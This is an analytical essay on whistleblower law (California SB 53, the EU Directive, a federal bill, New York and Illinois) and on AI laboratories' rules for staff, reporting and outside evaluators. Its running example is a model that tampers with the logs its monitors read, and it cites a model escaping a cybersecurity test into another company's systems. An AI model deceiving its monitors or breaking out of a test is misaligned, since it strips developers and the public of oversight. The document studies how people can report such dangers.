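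The most likely violation is a failure to report the incident. A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. A model's deception counts as such an incident if the model used it to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The 50-person threshold applies here too, because of the term "catastrophic risk". But the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the chance of a disaster has materially increased, and a model that hides from its monitors may well be closer to escaping control. She does not have to show that a disaster is likely or that anyone has been hurt.

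If she tells her manager on 1 March, and the company discovers the incident that day, it has until 16 March to report it. If she reasonably believes on 17 March that it has not done so, section 1102.5 protects her if she reports the failure to the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. She would have to describe the deception to explain what the company failed to report, so the protection should extend to that description. She may not know whether the company has filed a report, because these filings are not public. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gives companies a good reason to tell their staff when they have filed one.

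Her original warning to her manager has the weakest protection, even though it comes when the company could most easily fix the problem. On 1 March the company has not yet missed a deadline, so she may have no violation to report. The law protects her better if she later complains that the company ignored the incident. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not protecting people who warn, even internally, of the risk of a critical safety incident.

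She might have another violation to report on the first day. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If the developer has promised in its framework to suspend any model that tampers with its logs, and managers knowingly leave this one running, they have broken SB 53. She will struggle to identify a breach if the developer has promised only to "manage such risks appropriately". Specific wording in a public framework therefore makes it easier for staff to report breaches and for the state to enforce the framework.

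If the engineer's job were to maintain the monitors, she would probably be a covered employee. The law would then protect her if she reported the danger itself to her manager or the Attorney General on 1 March, but only if she had reasonable cause to believe it met the catastrophic-risk test. Otherwise she too would need a violation to report. A contractor doing the same job would have neither protection. No California whistleblower law would protect either of them for sending the logs to METR or a newspaper.

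### The European Union's rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, so an employee's enforceable rights come from her own country's legislation. The Directive doesn't require a minimum number of casualties. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act itself.

European law still protects only reports of breaches, but it requires companies to address more dangers than California law does. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that its signatories must assess. If a signatory released a highly persuasive model without assessing that risk, an employee in Paris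 could report a suspected breach, but California law might not protect a colleague in San Francisco who raised the same concern. Protection is less clear for reports about models used only inside a company, because the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market.

The Directive protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, subcontractors' staff, volunteers and shareholders. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 gives relatives no such protection, although in many San Francisco Bay Area couples both partners work in AI.

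To qualify for protection, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach. They may report it inside the company or directly to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

Since November 2025 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has run a reporting channel. The channel accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the Office's staff can ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority. But before August 2026, someone who used the channel to report a breach of the AI Act could be sure of the Directive's protection only if the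 problem also fell within a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The Directive protects people who go public only in narrow circumstances:

- She has already reported to an authority, and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
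- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

An engineer who reported a model's deception to the AI Office would have a good case for speaking to a journalist after hearing nothing for six months, but a much weaker one if the office had sent a reasoned reply and the engineer disagreed with it.

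No contract or company policy can waive the rights that European law gives people who report breaches. A person who reasonably believes that she must reveal confidential information to expose a breach is not liable for revealing it. If she suffers harm at work after reporting, her employer must prove that it acted for another reason, whereas an employee in California must first produce evidence linking the harm to her report. But a researcher employed in San Francisco probably cannot use European law to stop her employer from dismissing her, even if the AI Office accepts her report.

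### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The protection would cover reports of security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law on AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a serious danger. The bill does not offer whistleblowers rewards like those the SEC pays.

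The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. California's test has almost the same wording but adds the catastrophic-risk threshold. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the broader test for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed before a dispute to force staff into private arbitration.

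Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the bill, an employee who had foreseen this could have warned the government if she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. Under SB 53, a covered employee would also have needed reason to believe that the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage or seriously hurt more than 50 people, which would be hard to argue for most break-ins.

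In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported that the standalone bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

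### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates the safety practices of frontier developers. It appears to contain no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law provides much of the missing protection. That law covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects reports of suspected violations of law or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a threat of significant harm to even one person can be enough. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, which gives the employer advance warning. She may skip this step in some cases, including when she reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious.

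Illinois widened its Whistleblower Act in 2025 to protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states. Employees in Illinois can already use the Act to report a dangerous model, whatever SB 315, the state's newer law on frontier models, adds. They could also report a breach of SB 315 as a violation of law.

Other states may pass similar laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew in 2026. The bill would protect employees who disclose problems at AI companies.

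### Could Congress displace the state laws?

Congress can override state law, a power that lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 acknowledges that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that it would create federal whistleblower protections but block state laws on model development for three years. Staff might therefore have gained federal protections but lost some state ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its sweeping pre-emption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

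Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into several bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. This clause targets laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but preserves laws that apply to employers and businesses generally. The summary lists no whistleblower protections.

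On that description, the July version would probably leave SB 53's ban on retaliation in place, since protecting staff is not one of the three areas. But it could remove much of what staff are allowed to report. If California could no longer require incident reports, the engineer in the worked case could not complain that her employer had failed to file one with the state. She might still have a claim, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, and the FRONTIER Act would create its own duty to report incidents. A covered employee would keep the right to report a catastrophic danger. A developer might also argue that the anonymous channel is a transparency obligation, though that argument seems weak.

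Trahan has since moved away from this approach. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes this more limited form of pre-emption more likely.

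President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The order is not a statute and does not repeal SB 53, and the state protections remain in force as of early December 2026.

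### The dispute over thresholds

One argument for a high threshold is secrecy. A report about a model may contain the laboratory's most valuable information, and each report exposes that information to more people. A low threshold could also let a disgruntled employee become harder to fire by attaching design documents to a complaint about a minor bug. Officials with little expertise in AI might then miss a serious warning among dozens of trivial ones. Restricting danger reports to staff who work on risk should improve the quality of the reports, and the Institute for Law & AI accepts this as an advantage.

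The secrecy argument is a better reason to limit who receives a report than to limit what the report can cover. A warning about a danger to 40 people is no more likely to leak from the Attorney General's office than one about a danger to 60. SB 53 already restricts the recipients and exempts the reports from public-records requests. The "specific and substantial danger" test would exclude trivial complaints, such as a report of a minor bug, even without the threshold of 50 people. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about SB 53 reports every year, which should help to show whether weak claims are a problem.

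Critics have a stronger case on uncertainty. Two managers could easily agree on whether a past accident had injured 50 people, but an employee has to apply that threshold to an accident that hasn't happened, involving a technology that nobody fully understands. She has no reliable way to tell which side of the threshold it would fall on. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will deter reports, which fits the simple model of a chilling effect.

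Suppose, as before, that the employee values reporting at 10 and that dismissal would cost her 100. She puts the chance of dismissal at 2% if the law protects her report and 15% if it does not. If *q* is the chance that the law protects her, her expected cost is

2*q* + 15(1 − *q*) = 15 − 13*q*

She reports only if her expected cost is below 10, which requires *q* to be above about 38%. A safety researcher who sees a model give expert help with a pathogen might put *q* at 90%. Her expected cost is then 3.3, so she reports. The engineer who found the altered logs might put *q* at 20%. Her expected cost is then 12.4, so she keeps quiet, although the law might have protected her.

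A staff member may also doubt that a report would achieve anything. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a developer has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

The EU deals with secrecy more directly, by setting a fairly low bar for protecting reports to an authority and a much higher one for protecting public disclosures, which put secrets at the greatest risk. California could take a similar approach by dropping the casualty threshold for confidential reports to the Attorney General. A laboratory can already do the same in its own policy, because these laws set only a minimum.

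| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Whom the policy must cover | Reports it must permit | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53's safety duties | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered employee with authority to act |
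| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | All employees | A suspected violation of law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a superior, or an employee with authority to investigate or correct it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended to the AI Act | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The internal channel, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in narrow cases |
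| New York's general whistleblower law | In force; the RAISE Act adds duties whose breach staff can report from 1 January 2027 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | A suspected violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, or a public body, usually after an attempt to tell the employer |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | In force | Employees | A suspected violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | A supervisor or a government agency |
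| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not yet law | Current and former employees; independent contractors | An AI security weakness or violation; a substantial and specific danger | The federal government or someone responsible inside the company |

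## Acceptable-use rules for data, devices, messaging and outside contacts

An engineer who has a legal right to report a dangerous model still has to collect the evidence, perhaps discuss it with a colleague, and send it to somebody, and she could break an acceptable-use rule at any step. Her employer will also find it easier to defend dismissing her for copying a file than for complaining, so the wording of these rules can matter as much as the law that protects her report.

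A precise acceptable-use rule names the object (such as model weights), the act (copying), the place (any device outside the secure cluster), the exceptions, and the person who may authorise something the rule otherwise forbids. OpenAI lists "exfiltration of internal information" as misconduct, which names an act and a very broad object but no exceptions and no one who can give permission. Its internal security policy may fill these gaps.

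### Access and copying

Limits on access stop insiders from stealing weights and reduce what a hacker can reach with one employee's password. Limits on copying keep files on systems the company can protect. An honest employee can break either kind of limit. For example, the engineer described earlier, who noticed that a model had been altering the logs its monitors read, might well want to save a copy of those logs before somebody deletes them.

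Three entries in OpenAI's misconduct list of January 2026 bear on what she does next:

- **Security:** breaches of the security policies, such as improper access and exfiltration.
- **Confidential information:** unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, and the use of a former employer's confidential documents at OpenAI.
- **Theft:** taking documents outside the company's IT system, "unless protected by law", and using company information or property "for personal purposes".

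If she emails the logs to California's Attorney General, all three entries could describe her conduct, but only the theft entry has an exception for legally protected copying. OpenAI also promises in the same policy that staff are always free to report to an outside authority. An arbitrator would probably read the two passages together, but an anxious employee might not. OpenAI could fix this by repeating the exception in all three entries.

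She would still have to work out what "protected by law" means. American courts usually decide whether the law protected an act of copying long afterwards, by weighing a list of factors.

### How courts judge copied documents

Most of the American case law comes from disputes about discrimination. Kathleen Niswander, an employee of the Cincinnati Insurance Company, joined a class action accusing it of discriminating against women. She sent her lawyers emails about her own performance, along with confidential customer files that she hoped would help her remember acts of retaliation. The company had three policies that expressly banned such disclosures, according to Ohio Employer Law Blog (2008), and it dismissed her in December 2005.

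Niswander lost her case in the Sixth Circuit, *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008). According to the law firm Plunkett Cooney, employees who take part in a discrimination case have strong protection, but the customer files she disclosed did not support the claims in the class action. The court therefore treated her disclosure as opposition to unlawful conduct, and the law protects such opposition only if it is reasonable. She had admitted that the files were not proof of retaliation, and PLANSPONSOR's *Court Upholds Termination after Privacy Violation During Discrimination Litigation* (2008) reports that the court considered this admission fatal to her claim.

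Joyce Quinlan, a human resources officer at the engineering company Curtiss-Wright, believed it had passed her over for promotion because she was a woman. She secretly copied more than 1,800 pages and gave them to her lawyer. Many contained colleagues' salaries and social security numbers, and she had signed a confidentiality agreement, according to Littler (2010), a law firm that represents employers. A jury found that the company had fired her for the protected use of documents at a deposition (sworn questioning before trial). In 2010, the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld her award of more than $10 million, including legal fees, according to Cole Schotz, another law firm.

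The two courts used overlapping lists of questions. The Sixth Circuit had six factors and New Jersey had seven.

| Question | Helps the employee | Helps the employer | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did she get the document? | It reached her in her normal work | She searched offices or files for it | Both |
| Who received it? | Her lawyer | Colleagues or outsiders with no need to see it | Both |
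| What does it contain? | Direct evidence for her claim | Trade secrets, legal advice or private data | Both |
| What did company policy cover? | There was no clear rule, or the company rarely enforced it | A clear rule that the company regularly enforced | Both |
| Could she have preserved the evidence another way? | She had reason to fear that somebody would destroy it | Her lawyer could have requested it in the lawsuit | Both |
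| Why did she hand it over? | The other side had formally requested it | She thought it might be useful later | Sixth Circuit |
| Was its value worth the disruption? | It was important and caused little disruption | It was marginal and disrupted the business | New Jersey |

New Jersey's last factor is how the court's decision would affect the purposes of the state's discrimination law and the balance between employers' and employees' rights. No single factor settles a case under either test. The Sixth Circuit asked overall whether the employee had acted reasonably in the circumstances, according to Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit applies balancing test in retaliation case* (2008).

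Suppose the engineer works with the altered logs every day, copies the 20 pages that show the problem, and sends them only to the Attorney General. She got the logs in her normal work, chose a suitable recipient and kept to relevant material. She has a good reason to copy the pages instead of describing them, because the model might alter the logs again. The company's clear ban and any secret design details in the logs count against her. If she had instead downloaded 2,000 files from another team's folder in case one proved useful, almost every factor would favour the company.

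But she couldn't rely on this, because none of these cases concerned a dangerous AI model, and a court applying California's SB 53 might use a different test. In an age-discrimination case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, wrote that it did not want to encourage employees to "rifle through confidential files". Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Is employee copying of documents protected activity or unlawful stealing?* (2018) quotes this passage and concludes that employees would struggle to show that such copying is protected.

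Other whistleblower laws may give more protection to employees who take documents. *When Taking Health Information Is Protected Activity* describes an employee of the chemical company Celanese who took company documents and gave them to the federal tax authority. He won his retaliation claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud. His case is closer to a safety report because he went to a public body, although his report was about money.

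Copying can also lead to prosecution. Ivonne Saavedra, a New Jersey school board employee, gave her lawyer copied documents for her lawsuit against the board. When the lawyer produced them in the case, the board told the county prosecutor, who charged her with official misconduct and theft. The state's Supreme Court let the charges stand and held that the *Quinlan* test did not control a criminal case, according to HRMA-NJ's *New Jersey Supreme Court's Saavedra Decision Serves as Warning to Employees* (2015). Immunity from trade-secret claims might not help someone in her position.

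Employers also take a risk when they punish employees for gathering evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Self-Help Discovery Carries Serious Risks in Employment Disputes* warns that juries may dislike companies that do this, whether or not the law protected the employees' actions.

### What a copying rule should specify

A laboratory can remove much of this uncertainty for its staff by answering the courts' questions in its own rules. The rules should separately cover opening a file, copying it within company systems and taking it outside them, since an employee may have permission to do one but not the others.

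The rule on taking files outside the laboratory could allow an employee to give a named agency, or her own lawyer, copies of records she can already open for her job. It could limit her to the pages she reasonably believes are needed to show the danger. The exception should exclude model weights and customers' conversations, because she can almost always describe a problem without them. For ordinary work, the rule should name who can approve a transfer, such as the head of the team that owns the data.

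The laboratory could also reduce employees' need to take evidence home by giving all of them a button that locks a copy of a log or test result inside the company's systems, where neither they nor their managers could change it. An employee could then tell the Attorney General that the record existed and where to find it. Engineers would have to use the button for routine debugging as well, or pressing it would mark someone as a potential whistleblower. The company would benefit in court, because an employee who ignored a safe way to preserve evidence would have a weaker excuse for taking it home.

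### Private channels and disappearing messages

OpenAI lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct under two headings. "Business Records" also covers failing to keep records under a legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve material for an expected lawsuit or investigation. "Security" also covers creating alternative channels without permission. The first heading is about record-keeping and the second is about secrecy. These aims conflict over disappearing messages, which help keep information secret but erase the record.

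An employee may have a good security reason to use an encrypted app with disappearing messages. If her messages are deleted after a week, a thief who unlocks her phone can read seven days of conversation instead of several years. This is particularly useful for a team discussing a weakness it has not yet fixed.

But a court or regulator looking for evidence also finds only seven days of messages. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve employees' chats during an antitrust case, after many were automatically deleted within 24 hours. Safety investigators need records too, since they may have to establish who knew about a dangerous test result and when.

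Deleting messages can also hurt the employee. If a manager approves a disclosure to an outside evaluator in a message that disappears a week later, the employee can't prove she had permission. Signal chats were part of the dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. A laboratory should require managers to record any such approval in a company system, and should not punish an employee for a manager's failure to do so.

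Bans on private channels can also catch people who share no secrets. For example, three colleagues who think a launch is premature might start a Signal group because their manager can read the office chat, and discuss only whether to raise the matter together. Starting the group would break a ban on all unapproved channels. So would a WhatsApp message about running late. The company is unlikely to punish anyone for that message, but because everybody breaks the rule, a manager can choose whom to discipline.

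A company can meet both its security and record-keeping needs by approving an encrypted app that deletes messages from phones quickly but stores a protected archive on the company's own servers. The archive will attract hackers, so the company has to limit who can open it and how long it keeps the messages. The archive also gives the employer a record of everything staff write in the app, which will not reassure the three colleagues.

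The rule should therefore apply only to particular information. For example, it could require staff to use the approved app for unpublished technical details and for decisions about releasing a model, and to keep those messages for a stated period. It could allow private messages about logistics, pay and working conditions, as well as an employee's own views on safety if they contain no restricted technical details. It should also exempt conversations with lawyers and government agencies. The security team should publish the list of approved apps, and the legal department should announce when a legal hold begins and ends so that employees know when they must preserve messages for a case.

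### Searches of personal phones

A company that suspects an employee of stealing a design may want to search her phone. The phone probably also contains messages to her family and doctor, and perhaps to a lawyer or the Attorney General's office. An employee who expects a search may decide never to contact a lawyer or that office.

California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff to disclose personal social media, a term that includes text messages and email. But an employer may still ask for material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, if it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A vague conduct rule makes this exception much wider, because a company that counts any failure to "handle information responsibly" as misconduct can investigate almost any conversation about work.

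An employee's consent to a search offers her little protection if she could be dismissed for refusing. The laboratory should have to make a written request that names the file or conversation it wants, the dates to be searched and the rule it thinks she broke. Someone outside her management line should make the request, which should exclude her communications with lawyers and public agencies. An outside examiner could then search for that item and give the company nothing else.

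### Monitoring that can identify a reporter

Laboratories have good reason to monitor their systems, because they need to notice quickly when somebody begins to copy model weights. But the resulting records can also reveal who made an anonymous report.

OpenAI tells staff that it cannot access the metadata of an anonymous report to its Integrity Line to work out who sent it. This protects the reporter's contact with the hotline, but the file server still has records of who opened and downloaded each document. Suppose 400 people are allowed to open a folder of test results, 30 of them opened one document in the two weeks before a report about it, and four downloaded it. Anyone who can search those records can narrow the suspects from 400 to four without any data from the hotline.

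A careful employee might avoid being monitored by writing her report at home on her own computer. But if she takes a test result home to quote it accurately, she breaks the company's rule against moving documents outside its IT system. The company could resolve this by allowing staff to describe a safety concern in their own words on their own devices, and restricting only the transfer of files.

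OpenAI goes further in the EU appendix to its policy. It promises to reveal a reporter's identity, or information that could identify them, only to authorised personnel unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure. This limits who may learn the name but does not expressly stop an authorised person from searching for it.

A rule for investigators could state which records they may search and for which suspected breaches, and forbid any search meant to discover who made a protected report. The rule could also require two people outside the reporter's management line to approve each search of file-access records, and require a log of what the investigator typed. Automatic alerts about copied weights could continue without approval, because they detect copying regardless of who does it.

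If a newspaper and a regulator received the same document in the same week, even an honest search for the newspaper's source might reveal who went to the regulator. The company could give the search to an outside investigator who must not pass on the identity of anyone who made only a protected report. Staff might still doubt this promise, particularly if their managers chose the investigator.

### Opinions about the employer

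Rules on public speech stop staff from revealing secrets or appearing to speak for the company. They can also stop an employee from voicing a worry that reveals nothing technical.

A researcher might post, "I don't think we test our models for long enough." Her readers may know where she works and suspect that she has seen something alarming. Managers might disagree about whether the post is an opinion or a leak. If the rule bans "disparaging" remarks, the decision also depends on how offended the manager feels, much like the Cincinnati ordinance against annoying passers-by.

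A rule on public statements is easier to apply if it allows criticism and specifies the information that staff may not publish. Under such a rule, a researcher could give her view of her employer's testing or call its public safety plan weak, but she could not reveal how long an unreleased model was tested or quote from an unpublished draft of the plan. She would need the communications department's approval only to speak in the company's name. California law bars employers from controlling their staff's political activities, so a laboratory there should not require staff to get permission before supporting a bill on AI safety.

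Even this version is open to argument, because the researcher's opinion probably rests on what she has seen at work, and an attentive reader could infer a good deal from "I wouldn't release the next model". Almost any opinion from an insider hints at something, so a laboratory that punishes such hints will silence most informed criticism. It would do better to accept vague hints and enforce the rule against specific disclosures.

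### Bets and trades on inside information

Suppose an engineer learns on Monday that her laboratory will release a model on Friday, and on Tuesday she bets $5,000 on a prediction market that it will be released that week. To apply a rule against betting on inside information, an investigator has to establish what she knew on Monday, whether it was public, and whether she placed the bet. The investigator can do this from emails and account records, without judging whether the bet was loyal or made in good faith.

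OpenAI's ban on using company information "for personal purposes" would probably cover the bet, but it could also cover much else. Quinlan's employer had banned staff from using confidential information for "private purposes", according to Littler, and a lawsuit about one's own promotion could reasonably count as a private purpose. So could a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission by someone who hopes for a reward. A precise rule would ban trading or betting on company information, and passing tips to others who do, and would state that a lawful whistleblower reward is not personal gain.

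The word "inside" is still a little vague. An engineer may sense from her daily work that models are improving faster than outsiders think. A laboratory can avoid deciding whether that counts by banning staff from all bets on its own models and its competitors', whatever they know. This is overbroad, since it would also stop a cleaner from betting $10 on a guess. But nobody needs to place a bet to warn of a danger, so the ban would deter almost no safety reports, whereas a similarly broad ban on expressing opinions would deter many.

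The rule on shares needs more detail because staff receive them as pay and have a legitimate reason to sell. It should specify which companies it covers, including suppliers and customers whose share prices might react to the laboratory's plans, and who must approve a sale. More laboratory staff will need this guidance as their employers go public. Anthropic was planning to do so in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

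METR, whose internal confidentiality policy warns about prediction markets, is also one of the outsiders to whom laboratory staff may now speak most freely.

### Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators

Rules on outside contacts protect secrets, but an outside evaluator cannot assess a model if staff are afraid to answer the evaluator's questions. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement with the evaluator METR meant to encourage staff to talk to it. According to CNA, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

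An employee can apply this rule fairly easily. She presumably has colleagues who work on alignment, and can ask herself whether she would tell them about a test result. The recipients are also identifiable people with company laptops. A rule that allowed conversations with "trusted safety organisations" would leave her to decide which organisations to trust.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to CNA. An earlier CNA report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, described these categories as material that Anthropic could redact from METR's publications, and included only "certain model architecture details" rather than all architecture. If architecture is off limits, an employee might break a rule by explaining a dangerous design to METR. If Anthropic can only redact it, she may explain the design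 and leave the company to remove it from the published report. Anthropic needs to make clear in its internal instructions which rule applies.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden information. Other evaluators have fewer rights under the system of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

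| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An employee who is allowed to tell METR about a model that alters its logs might therefore not be allowed to tell SecureBio, even though both are approved evaluators. Staff need a page that lists each evaluator's personnel by name, what they are investigating and what employees may tell them. It should also name someone who can extend that permission when an evaluator asks about something new.

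The arrangement leaves Anthropic with considerable control because it chooses the evaluators and assigns each to a tier. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that disputes arise because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence of risk.

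### What a broad exclusion hid

METR's report of 5 November 2026 shows how much such a dispute can affect. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

According to extracts published by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had internal test scores, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR stated that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version.

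Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. This rule is clear, since two managers would seldom disagree about whether Anthropic had published a figure. But METR had come to study non-public information, so the rule covered nearly everything it had learned. Such a rule can leave the public unable to check the evidence for a danger that an evaluator has discovered.

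Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the exact causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

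That is a serious argument, and stronger than an appeal to profit alone. But almost any good evidence about what speeds up AI research could also help somebody speed it up. If a laboratory can remove all of it, outsiders have to trust either the company or the evaluator. METR also reviewed the public risk report that Anthropic had issued in August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. That finding gives outsiders less reason to trust the company's own account.

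McCandlish noted that this work was separate from the embedded-evaluator arrangement, so the redactions do not show how Anthropic will apply its October terms. If those terms allow redaction only for customer data, privileged information and architecture, Anthropic would have no obvious basis for removing a staff survey or a total for computing power. The public would then get much more information than it did under the November terms, though this would depend heavily on how broadly the company read "architecture".

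An earlier review suggests that narrower redactions are practical. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted version and publicly assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with the reasons for them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. The November report covered more commercially sensitive material, so a laboratory could fairly argue for more redactions, but not necessarily for a right to redact everything.

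Even under the November terms, METR could state that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust. A laboratory could give its staff a similar right. An employee who is not allowed to describe a model's architecture to an evaluator could still say that she has a safety concern about it. The evaluator could then request the details from someone authorized to release them, and would know if the laboratory refused.

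## Policies for raising concerns inside a laboratory

If an engineer finds altered logs and tells her employer, the company's policy for raising concerns determines who reads her report, how quickly they answer and what protects her job. SB 53 requires large developers to give some staff an anonymous reporting channel, but each company decides most of the other details.

OpenAI has published two versions of its policy. The October 2024 version was three pages long (OpenAI, 2024). Its replacement, released on 12 January 2026, has 13 pages, including extra terms for particular countries (OpenAI, 2026).

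| Part of the policy | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, interns, agents, the extended workforce and anyone else providing services |
| Safety concerns | Breaches of law or company policy on AI safety | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm |
| Belief required | Good faith, with no definition | A reasonable belief |
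| Deadlines | None | For misconduct only: two business days to acknowledge a report, 30 days to give an update |
| Anonymous reporters | Staff may not try to identify them | OpenAI cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify them |
| Reports to authorities | OpenAI "does not prohibit" them | Staff are "always free" to make them, without notice |

### Who may report, and what they must believe

The 2026 version of OpenAI's policy mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union. OpenAI may therefore not have promised to protect an American researcher who resigns over a launch and reports it a week later, even though she may still need the company's cooperation to sell her shares.

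OpenAI now defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred, or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". This is a low bar for safety concerns. An engineer meets it if she reasonably believes that somebody should look at a model's logs again, even if she does not believe the model is dangerous.

OpenAI does not protect people who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading. The policy does not address employees who sincerely hold an unreasonable belief. They have not lied, but they do not meet its definition of good faith, which requires a reasonable belief. In 2024 OpenAI promised protection even if a concern later proved "unsubstantiated", but the new version omits that promise. The definition should still protect most honest mistakes, because a reasonable belief can prove wrong, though a nervous employee would find the old sentence more reassuring.

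### Misconduct and safety concerns

In 2024 OpenAI listed AI safety as a subject for reports only where somebody had broken a law or a company policy. If an employee thought a lawful launch was reckless, OpenAI would treat this as a concern about a "business or policy decision" and refer it to the team responsible for the subject, which might be the team the employee was worried about.

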